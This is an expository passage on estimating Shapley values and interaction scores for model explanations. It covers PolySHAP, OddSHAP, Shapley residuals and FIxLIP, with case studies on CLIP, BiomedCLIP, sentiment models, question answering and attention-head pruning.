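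The CLIP test is the best evidence on a large game that is not made of trees. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, and the players were 60 to 72 image patches and words. Thies and colleagues estimated Faith-Banzhaf pair scores for 200 image–caption pairs, with budgets between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Exact scores are infeasible to compute at this size, so they ranked the patches and words by each explanation and measured how CLIP's score changed as they inserted or deleted the top-ranked ones. ProxySHAP without the correction outperformed both ProxySPEX and the linear regression designed for this task. A regression on pairs among 72 players has 2,629 unknowns, so it has no unique solution at 1,000 calls, where one would expect a tree proxy to help most.

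With the correction, ProxySHAP took about ten times as long and was no more accurate. On a smaller set of 30 image–caption pairs, ProxySHAP also predicted the output for random coalitions better than the regression at low budgets, and it needed far fewer calls than ProxySPEX. The R² in that test divides the error by the total size of v instead of its variance, so even a constant prediction can score above zero. These values are therefore not comparable with those for SPEX.

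## Interaction terms as a way to estimate ordinary Shapley values

Interaction columns can help even someone who wants only one Shapley value per feature. KernelSHAP's additive fit treats every interaction as noise, and a regression with columns for pairs or triples can absorb part of that noise. To get Shapley values out of the richer fit, we split each group's coefficient equally among its members. In the running example, the order-2 Faith-Shap fit gives feature 1 a score of −0.4 and its three pairs scores of 7.6, 3.6 and 3.6, so

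$$-0.4 + \frac{7.6 + 3.6 + 3.6}{2} = 7.$$

The same sum gives −2.4 + 7.4 = 5 for feature 2 and −2.4 + 5.4 = 3 for each of features 3 and 4. These are the exact Shapley values, even though the order-2 fit is wrong on every coalition except the empty and full ones.

### Why the split returns the exact values

*PolySHAP* proves that the best fit g to a game v under the Shapley kernel has the same Shapley values as v, whatever columns the regression includes beyond the single features. Shifting credit between single features cannot improve the fit, because the regression has already optimized over those columns. The best additive fit to g is therefore also the best additive fit to v, and the coefficients of that additive fit are the Shapley values. The Shapley values of g can be computed from its coefficients by splitting each interaction's coefficient equally among its features.

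Even a bad choice of interaction terms can give the right Shapley values. If the only extra column in the running example is the pair {3, 4}, the fit over all coalitions gives that pair a coefficient of 13.33 and features 3 and 4 coefficients of −3.67 each. These numbers are useless as interaction scores because they assign most of the 12 to one pair. But adding half the pair's coefficient to each feature's own gives −3.67 + 6.67 = 3, which is the correct Shapley value.

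The extra columns therefore don't change the result when all coalitions are available, but they matter with only a sample. The equal split gives the Shapley values of g exactly, so error comes only from the part of v that g misses, and a good set of columns makes that part smaller.

### $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP

Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) introduced the first of these estimators, $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP, in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. It uses an idea from multicriteria decision making, where a game is k-additive if its Shapley interaction indices (SII) above order k are all zero. Such a game has far fewer parameters (n(n + 1)/2 instead of $2^n$ at order 2), so fitting it takes fewer evaluations.

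The unknowns in their regression are SII scores. The column for a pair is 1/6 if a coalition contains both members or neither, and −1/3 if it contains exactly one. If we treat this column as a game, the empty and full coalitions have the same value and the two members are interchangeable, so each member's Shapley value is zero. The same is true of the columns for larger groups. These columns therefore add nothing to any feature's Shapley value, so the coefficient on a single feature is already the estimate, without splitting interaction scores among their members.

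This also explains why the shortcut version of KernelSHAP-IQ returns exact Shapley values, since its pair columns are the same up to a constant. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* turned the method into an estimator for any game, including those used for data valuation and global feature importance.

$k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP and PolySHAP give the same estimates only when the sample contains every coalition. $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP fits an intercept and fixes only the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions, while PolySHAP matches both values exactly. *PolySHAP* recommends its own form because it has one fewer unknown and simpler columns.

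### PolySHAP and the price of a column

PolySHAP lets the user pick the groups, such as all pairs, all groups up to order k (which gives the Faith-Shap regression), or a random half of the pairs. It samples coalitions with every size equally likely, solves the regression and splits the coefficients.

Adding interaction terms requires a larger budget of evaluations. The error guarantee for the fit requires the number of evaluations to grow slightly faster than the number of unknowns, and with 79 features, adding all pairs raises the number of unknowns from 79 to 3,160. *PolySHAP* states only that the budget must exceed the number of unknowns, but it reports results near that minimum. The table gives the mean squared error of the Shapley estimates as a multiple of KernelSHAP's, for samples without complementary pairs.

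| Game | Features | Evaluations | Evaluations per unknown, all pairs | Error with all pairs | Error with half the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES (mortality) | 79 | 3,174 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 6,188 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Synthetic, correlated groups | 60 | 2,900 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4,749 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On NHANES there are only 14 more evaluations than unknowns, so the fit passes almost exactly through every sampled value, and all the effects of triples and larger groups end up in the coefficients. The break-even point with KernelSHAP is near 1.2 evaluations per unknown in these games. At 1.6, including half the pairs is still better than including all of them, but at 10 including all of them is better.

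The same thing happens at higher orders. For DistilBERT on 14-word reviews, adding all groups of four to a fit that already had the triples raised the mean error from 0.000065 to 0.0035, worse than KernelSHAP's 0.00015. A fit with pairs alone had the lowest error of the full-order fits, at 0.000053.

### Complementary pairs and the odd part of the game

KernelSHAP can get much of the gain from pair columns without adding them. *PolySHAP* proves that if every sampled coalition comes with its complement, KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as the regression with all pairs. On NHANES, paired KernelSHAP had a mean error of 0.0026, about half that of the best unpaired polynomial fit (0.0050).

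Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we swap a coalition for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the formula for feature i, a coalition that contains i and its complement, which lacks i, have weights of equal size and opposite sign:

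$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|-1}}\,\big(v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big).$$

Anything the two coalitions have in common cancels. The argument requires weights that are symmetric between small and large coalitions, so it also applies to the Banzhaf value but not to a weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.8.

The Fourier basis separates the two parts, because the function for a group is odd if the group has an odd number of members and even otherwise. The Fourier formula for Shapley values therefore uses only groups of odd size, and it divides each coefficient by the size of its group. In the running example, feature 1 gets −2(−2.75 − 3 · 0.75/3) = 7 from its own coefficient and the coefficients of its three triples.

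Sampling in complementary pairs also keeps the even part from affecting the estimates, as in Kernel Banzhaf. The regressions here can contain even columns, but the squared errors on a coalition and its complement sum to an odd term and an even term. The fit therefore splits into two separate problems, and only the odd one affects the Shapley values. Adding pairs to single features adds only even functions, so the estimates stay the same. For the same reason, going from order 3 to order 4 cannot change them. *PolySHAP* observed this pattern and conjectured that it holds for every odd order, which Fumagalli and colleagues prove. The smallest effect that can distort paired KernelSHAP's estimates is therefore one of three features.

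With pairing, two evaluations give only one equation for the odd part. In the ten PolySHAP games with up to 30 features, where evaluation budgets were large, the unpaired regression on all feature pairs had a lower mean error than paired KernelSHAP in eight, by factors of 1.1 to about 3. Pairing is safer when there are too few evaluations to fit the pairwise terms.

### Triples under paired sampling

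With paired samples, triples are the lowest-order interaction terms that can improve the estimates. *PolySHAP* reports that adding all triples lowered the mean error at least 50-fold on five tabular games with 8 to 15 features, where the model was a random forest, and 1.2-fold to 2.8-fold on four image and language games. The budgets were high for games of this size, at about a quarter of all coalitions for two of the tabular games.

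RegressionMSR, which fits boosted trees and corrects them, was 2.5 to about 30 times less accurate than the regression with triple interactions on those five tabular games, but more accurate on the four image and language games. We would expect the opposite if trees had an advantage only on tree models. A likely reason is that the neural networks have many interactions above order 4, which trees can partly capture but a cubic polynomial cannot.

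Pairing also raises the minimum budget. For 30 features, a regression up to order 3 has 4,525 unknowns, of which 4,090 belong to the odd part (30 single features and 4,060 triples). Each complementary pair gives one equation for that part, so a unique solution takes about 8,200 evaluations. The breast cancer experiment used 4,749 evaluations, and adding half of the triples made the error 3.6 times larger than KernelSHAP's. Beyond 60 features, any realistic budget covers only a small share of the triples, and PolySHAP's gains are modest.

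### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues build on this result, keeps only odd Fourier terms and lets a tree model choose them:

1. Draw coalitions together with their complements and evaluate v on each.
2. Fit boosted trees to the values.
3. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, return the exact Shapley values of the trees and stop.
4. Otherwise extract the trees' largest Fourier coefficients of odd order, as ProxySPEX does, and keep enough groups to have one unknown for every ten evaluations.
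5. Regress the odd part of v on the single features and these groups, using the Shapley kernel and fixing the total at v(N) − v(∅).
6. Compute the Shapley values from the coefficients with the Fourier formula.

With 30 features and 3,000 evaluations, the regression has 300 unknowns, so it keeps 270 groups, whereas a full order-3 fit would need 4,060 triples. The trees only choose which columns enter the regression. A poor choice makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it in the limit, because the recovery argument holds for any set of columns. A pure tree proxy does not have this guarantee.

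Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight games, with 30 predictions each and roughly 100 evaluations per feature. All methods used complementary pairs. The table gives mean squared errors as multiples of the error of Leverage SHAP, the additive fit.

| Game | Features | PolySHAP, order 3 | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
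| Real estate | 15 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Images (vision transformer) | 16 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.25 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, independent features | 60 | – | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic, correlated groups | 60 | – | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES | 79 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5 against 2.6 for RegressionMSR. On the five games with 30 or more features, its error was 4 to about 70 times lower than RegressionMSR's. But the explained model is a tree ensemble in all five, and RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks. So there is no evidence yet that OddSHAP leads on a large game that does not come from trees.

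The number of unknowns matters here too. At 10,000 evaluations, a regression with about 1,000 unknowns had at least 6 times less error than the additive fit on every game shown, and 62 times less on breast cancer. With one unknown for every two evaluations, the gains shrank or reversed. In a paired sample, that ratio leaves only one equation per unknown, as in the all-pairs fit on NHANES. Below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP is just the tree proxy, and it was about as accurate as RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP.

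The number of unknowns in OddSHAP's regression grows with the budget, so the regression time grows with the cube of the budget, and Fumagalli and colleagues advise capping the unknowns when the budget is large. On simpler games, a method with a fixed design can be more accurate. The one Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It was about 7 times more accurate than OddSHAP on breast cancer but about 35 to 40 times less accurate on the two neural networks, whose Fourier coefficients remain substantial beyond order 5.

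## What interactions show that Shapley values hide

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead about what a feature does. Take the games $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$, where $x_i$ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise. Both games give each feature a Shapley value of 1. But feature 1 always adds 1 in the first game, while in the second it adds nothing on its own and 2 when feature 2 is present. The pair's interaction score is 0 in the first game and 2 in the second. Every index that averages discrete derivatives gives these scores, because the empty coalition is the only one that excludes both features.

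A feature's effects can also cancel. In the game $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$, feature 1 adds 1 to the value of coalition {2}, subtracts 1 from that of {3}, and changes nothing at the empty coalition or at {2, 3}. Its Shapley value and every other semivalue are zero because {2} and {3} have the same size and so the same weight. Yet the game is always zero without feature 1. The pair scores, +1 for {1, 2} and −1 for {1, 3}, show both effects.

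*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example about admissions. An algorithm scores applicants by g + d − 2gd, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. It admits anyone with a score above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, but a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both values of each feature are equally common and the features are independent, knowing only her gender gives an expected score of 1, as does knowing only her department, while knowing both gives 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. KernelSHAP gives both features a value of 0 for her rejection, while the pair score is −2.

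### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues measure how much a single score leaves out. They treat coalitions as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. The gradient ∇v lists the change in v along every edge. The partial gradient $\nabla_i v$ keeps the changes along edges where feature i joins, which are its marginal contributions, and sets the rest to zero.

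If feature i adds the same amount to every coalition, some game has exactly $\nabla_i v$ as its gradient. Otherwise, one can look for the game $v_i$ whose gradient comes closest to it in squared error. Stern and Tettenhorst had proved in 2019 that, with $v_i(\varnothing) = 0$, the value of $v_i$ on the full coalition is the Shapley value of i. The Shapley residual is the part that this fit misses:

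$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

It is zero exactly when feature i does not interact with any other feature. Its length has a simple form in the Fourier basis, because $v_i$ has the coefficient F(T)/|T| for every group T that contains i and zero for all other groups:

$$\|r_i\|^2 = 2^{n+1} \sum_{T \ni i} \Big(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\Big) F(T)^2, \qquad \|\nabla_i v\|^2 = 2^{n+1} \sum_{T \ni i} F(T)^2.$$

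With two features, the residual's length is half the absolute pair score. It is therefore 0 for $x_1 + x_2$ and 1 for $2x_1x_2$. For the running example:

| Feature | Shapley value | Squared length of $\nabla_i v$ | Squared length of the residual | Ratio of the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 448 | 116.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 5 | 304 | 116.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 144 | 76.5 | 0.73 |

Features 3 and 4 have the highest ratio because they contribute only when all the other features are present. Feature 1 has the lowest because part of its effect (2) does not depend on the others.

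Kumar and colleagues found that the effects of a feature nearly cancel in a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the tree predicts 0.01, against an average prediction of 0.24. Knowing only the light reading raises the expected prediction to 0.40, and knowing only the hour raises it to 0.25. Light adds 0.16 when it comes first and subtracts 0.24 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.04, and a user would conclude that light hardly mattered. The residual's length is 0.20, five times the magnitude of the Shapley value, and the pair score is −0.40.

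Residuals also work for groups, because a group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, features 2 and 3 each have a non-zero residual, but the two residuals sum to zero, so these features interact only with each other. In most games, a residual shows that a feature interacts, while pair scores show with which features and in which direction. Computing a residual exactly requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, which Kumar and colleagues consider feasible for up to 20 or 30 features.

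### A film review and a house in San Francisco

Fumagalli and colleagues explain a DistilBERT sentiment model's positive prediction for a film review. The word "forget" has a negative score of its own, but the prediction comes largely from the pair "never" and "forget". Single-feature scores have to divide that effect between the two words. Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-feature methods assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails".

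The second case from Fumagalli and colleagues is a house in San Francisco, for which a small neural network predicts a price of $454,000. Longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values, which suggests that being far west and being far north each raise the price. When pair scores are added, latitude's own score drops almost to zero, and most of its credit moves to the latitude–longitude pair.

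Part of this shift comes from how the index is defined. The scores are k-SII at order 2, which subtracts half the sum of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. Latitude's score is near zero because half the sum of its pair scores is close to its Shapley value.

The pair score also depends on how features are removed. Fumagalli and colleagues replace an absent feature with its mean, and the data set's mean location is near latitude 35.6 and longitude −119.6. Removing the latitude of this San Francisco house therefore moves it into the Pacific, removing the longitude moves it to Yosemite National Park, and removing both moves it to the Central Valley. The pair score compares the network's predicted prices at these three places and at the house's true location, but the training data contain no houses in the ocean.

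### Which word matches which part of the image

Models such as CLIP turn an image and a text into two vectors and output the cosine of the angle between them as a similarity score. Suppose an image shows a dog and a cat, and the caption names both. One model matches each word to the right animal, so its game is

$$x_{\text{“dog”}}\,x_{\text{dog patch}} + x_{\text{“cat”}}\,x_{\text{cat patch}}.$$

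Another model matches "dog" to the cat and "cat" to the dog. In both games, all four features have a Shapley value of 1/2, and any other semivalue also gives all four the same score in both. A heat map of single scores therefore looks the same whether a model matches every word correctly or wrongly, and only the pair scores differ.

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, computes such pair scores. The players are the image patches and the text tokens, and v(S) is the similarity when all players outside S are masked. FIxLIP fits a constant, a score for each player and a score for each pair by least squares. As in weighted Banzhaf interactions, it weights each subset S by the probability of drawing S when each player is kept independently with probability p.

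Independence also saves computation, because one can mask the image and the caption separately. Each masked image and each masked caption goes through its encoder once, and the method then computes the cosine for every combination. For example, 2,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions take 3,000 encoder runs and yield two million values of v. Baniecki and colleagues used about that many values per explanation and found that the model runs were more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. However, the values reuse the same masked inputs, so in this example the score for a pair of patches rests on only 2,000 different images.

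To test the matching, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. They measured what share of the total interaction weight had the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the rest of the image. Random scores would give a share of 0.25. The table gives averages over 500 inputs for a CLIP model, by number of objects in the caption.

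| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single scores from gradients) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

As the dog-and-cat example predicts, single scores fall towards chance when the caption names more objects. This result was almost inevitable, so the test confirms the argument more than it ranks the methods, and Baniecki and colleagues call it a sanity check. The test also assumes that the model's interactions have the expected signs. If CLIP matched "dog" to the cat, a correct explanation would lose points. With the same method, the newer encoder SigLIP-2 scores about 0.90 and CLIP about 0.83, but the gap may come from better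 matching in the model or from a better fit of the explanation.

The second test measures how well the scores predict the model's output. For each number of tokens, Baniecki and colleagues used the explanation to pick the subsets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity, then ran the model on both. A good explanation gives a wide gap between the two outputs. Over 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, FIxLIP produced the widest gaps, and it also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity. XCLIP, which won the matching test, did poorly, probably because it doesn't score single tokens or pairs within the image or within the caption. A p of 0.7 worked better when at least half of the input remained, and a p of 0.3 worked better when less remained. In later tests on the same kind of model, the tree-based ProxySHAP did better than this regression.

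FIxLIP gets harder to apply as inputs grow. A CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues by default keep only the roughly 72 tokens with the largest single scores and estimate the 2,556 pairs among them. This filter can drop tokens that have strong interactions. In the game $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$, feature 1 has a single score of zero, so the filter would drop it first and lose both interactions.

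Some of the pairs that FIxLIP finds are useful for debugging. For a photograph whose caption mentions a doll and two parking meters, the strongest interaction is between the token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". This match is a bad reason for the high similarity score. A heat map would at most have highlighted the token and the patch separately, without showing the link between them.

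### Medical images and broken words

BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model for medical images and text. Its tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a large blood clot in the lungs, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, found that FIxLIP then spreads its scores over the fragments and gives much of the weight to the general term "angiogram". To fix this, they merge tokens into larger players before fitting, using a parser that finds which words depend on which. The phrase "saddle embolus" is then either present or absent, and most of the weight moves to it.

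Merging also improved the fit. On 128 short captions, the two strategies that merge whole phrases had the highest rank correlation with the model's output, with medians near 0.9. On captions of more than 30 words, merging reduced the input from over 70 players to fewer than 15, and the R² adjusted for the number of coefficients was much higher with merged players than with raw tokens, where it fell below zero on two captions.

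Rymarski and colleagues blame the large number of coefficients. But they sampled 50,000 coalitions, and an order-2 fit on 70 players has about 2,500 coefficients, so the adjustment would lower an R² of 0.7 only to 0.68. A large penalty suggests that they computed the adjusted R² on far fewer coalitions. The fits also describe different games, since the merged game never includes a caption with half a word, so a better fit to the merged game does not show a more accurate account of the original one.

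On the test that measures the model's response to chosen subsets, merging scored 0.79 against 0.73 for raw tokens on short captions, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, but raw tokens did slightly better on long ones. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the raw scores capture the model's scattered attention to background words. If so, the raw scores describe the model accurately, and merging makes them easier to read by hiding some of the model's behaviour.

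With ordinary Banzhaf weights (p = 1/2), the exact pair score of a merged phrase with an image patch is the sum of the scores of the phrase's fragments with that patch, because the Banzhaf interaction index is 2-efficient. A user could therefore fit the raw tokens and add up the scores afterwards. Merging first reduces noise and produces fewer nonsensical inputs.

The study's most useful finding is that the model can use shortcuts, such as the arrows radiologists often draw on images. In one case, the word "arrow" in the caption was strongly linked to a red arrow beside a spinal abnormality. In another, the arrow pointing to a breast nodule mattered more than the nodule. When Rymarski and colleagues turned a liver scan upside down, the similarity fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the remaining weight shifted from the anatomy to printed numbers. These are single examples, so they don't show how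 often the model relies on shortcuts.

### Question answering

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, with labels for the sentences a person needs to answer each question. Interaction scores can be checked against these labels. Kang and colleagues took the ten largest interactions from each method and computed the average share of their members that were labelled sentences. This share was higher for SPEX than for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at order 3 for every sample size, and SPEX came close to its best result with few samples. In one input of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

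The measure gives full marks to a "group" of one labelled sentence, so a method can score well without detecting that the model combined anything. The labels mark the sentences a person needs to answer the question, but a model that can answer without the text might use none of them, and an accurate explanation would then score badly.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain you. Asked to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The game's value was the model's logit for "true". Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley",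 "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues infer that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The four words together do bring that puzzle to mind, and telling the same story without them would test the inference directly.

Their third case is an image of a dog with a basketball, which the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT described as "A dog playing with a basketball." Shapley values highlighted the dog and the ball. SPEX also found a positive interaction between them, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog, because those parts are redundant. Kang and colleagues read the positive interaction as a sign that the model understands the relation between dog and ball. A weaker reading, that the word "playing" becomes unlikely if either the dog or the ball is missing, fits equally well.

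### Choosing what to remove

Interaction scores are more useful than Shapley values for choosing which features to delete to change the output. Suppose a game is worth 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.4 if feature 3 is present. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so someone who may delete only one feature would choose feature 1 or 2. The output would not change, because the other is still present. With a fit that has a coefficient of −1 on the pair {1, 2}, the user can see that deleting feature 3 is the only single deletion that lowers the output.

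SPEX and ProxySPEX both make this choice by optimising over the fitted function. Butler and colleagues report that, on texts and image–caption pairs, the features ProxySPEX chose changed the model's output by over 20% more than those chosen by an additive fit with a lasso penalty. At the same budget, SPEX beat the additive fit only on the sentiment task.

Butler and colleagues applied the same idea to attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history:

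1. Choose three neighbouring layers, which together have 96 heads. The heads are the players.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of heads. For each, set the outputs of all other heads in these layers to zero and record the accuracy on 120 questions.
3. Fit ProxySPEX and an additive lasso model to these accuracies.
4. Use each fit to choose the best subset of a given size, and test the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions.

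The evaluations took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor for each group of layers. The subsets ProxySPEX chose gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by the additive fit and the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. This held at all three sizes tested and for early, middle and late layers. Accuracy on unseen questions is stronger evidence than a close fit. But the test covers one model and one school subject, and with 111 questions, each answer changes accuracy by almost one percentage point.

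Butler and colleagues also report that interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, account for more of the fitted function in the late layers. Their removal rule can by itself produce interactions within a layer. After switching off some heads, they scale up the rest of that layer by 32 divided by the number of heads left, so each head's output depends on how many others in the layer remain. But the rule is the same in every layer, so it does not by itself explain the increase with depth.

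### Pairs of training images

In data attribution, the players are training examples. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had trained, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For a given test image, v(S) is the margin of the classifier trained on S, which is its logit for the correct class minus its highest logit for any other class. There are 1.25 billion pairs of training images, so a dense regression is infeasible, and about six classifiers per player was a small budget even for ProxySPEX.

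For the 60 test images examined, the strongest redundant pairs were training images that look much like the test image, so the second adds little once the first is there. The strongest synergistic groups often combined images with complementary features, sometimes from different classes. This evidence is visual, and retraining without each image of a pair separately, then without both, would show whether the predicted interaction is real.

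The scores also don't match the data. Butler and colleagues ranked the groups by Möbius coefficients, and a pair's Möbius coefficient is its joint effect when all other images are absent. But every classifier in the sample was trained on at least about 25,000 images. The Banzhaf interaction index describes training sets of that size, so it would have been the more natural choice.

### An interaction belongs to the game

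A model without interactions can still produce a game that has them. Kumar and colleagues consider the linear model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the two features have mean zero and correlation α. If absent features take values drawn independently of the present ones, the game is additive and the pair score is 0. If they instead take their expected value given the present feature, then v({1}) = 1 + 3α, v({2}) = 3 + α and v({1, 2}) = 4, so the pair score is −4α. This score is correct for the game, but it comes from the correlation between the features, so a user who attributes it to an interaction in the model would be mistaken.

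Whether two words interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the odds of a positive label are 1 with neither word, and each word doubles them, giving 2 with either one alone and 4 with both. On the odds scale, the pair score is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On the log-odds scale, the two effects add up and the pair score is 0.

Interaction scores also don't show where in a network a computation happens. Two networks with the same outputs on every masked input have the same game and the same scores, even if one combines "never" and "forget" in its second layer and the other in its last. Butler and colleagues' method finds which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how the model uses them to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. The experiment on attention heads gets closer to the mechanism because the players are parts of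 the model, but it still measures the effect of switching heads off.

Users who look only at the largest scores also miss any effect spread over many small ones. Fumagalli, Kang, Butler and their colleagues all say that interactions need better summaries or visualisations before people can use them easily. Users must also choose an index, and two reasonable indices can give the same pair opposite signs when a model has effects above the reported order.

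### Do the scores help people?

The experiments above measure how well the scores predict a model's output, match human labels or guide pruning, but not whether seeing interaction scores helps people understand a model or make better decisions. Baniecki and colleagues say that extensive user studies by Liang and colleagues show that people need pairwise interactions to understand complex multimodal models, but leave the usability of their own explanations to future research.

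Kumar and colleagues are more cautious about their residuals. They note that users already misunderstand what Shapley values represent, that residuals may be just as hard to understand, and that misreading them could do harm. They call for a study with human participants. One suitable design would show two groups the same prediction, give one group single scores and the other both single and pair scores, and ask both what the model would output if a particular word were deleted. Running the model without that word gives the right answer, so the comparison would not depend on which explanation people say they prefer.
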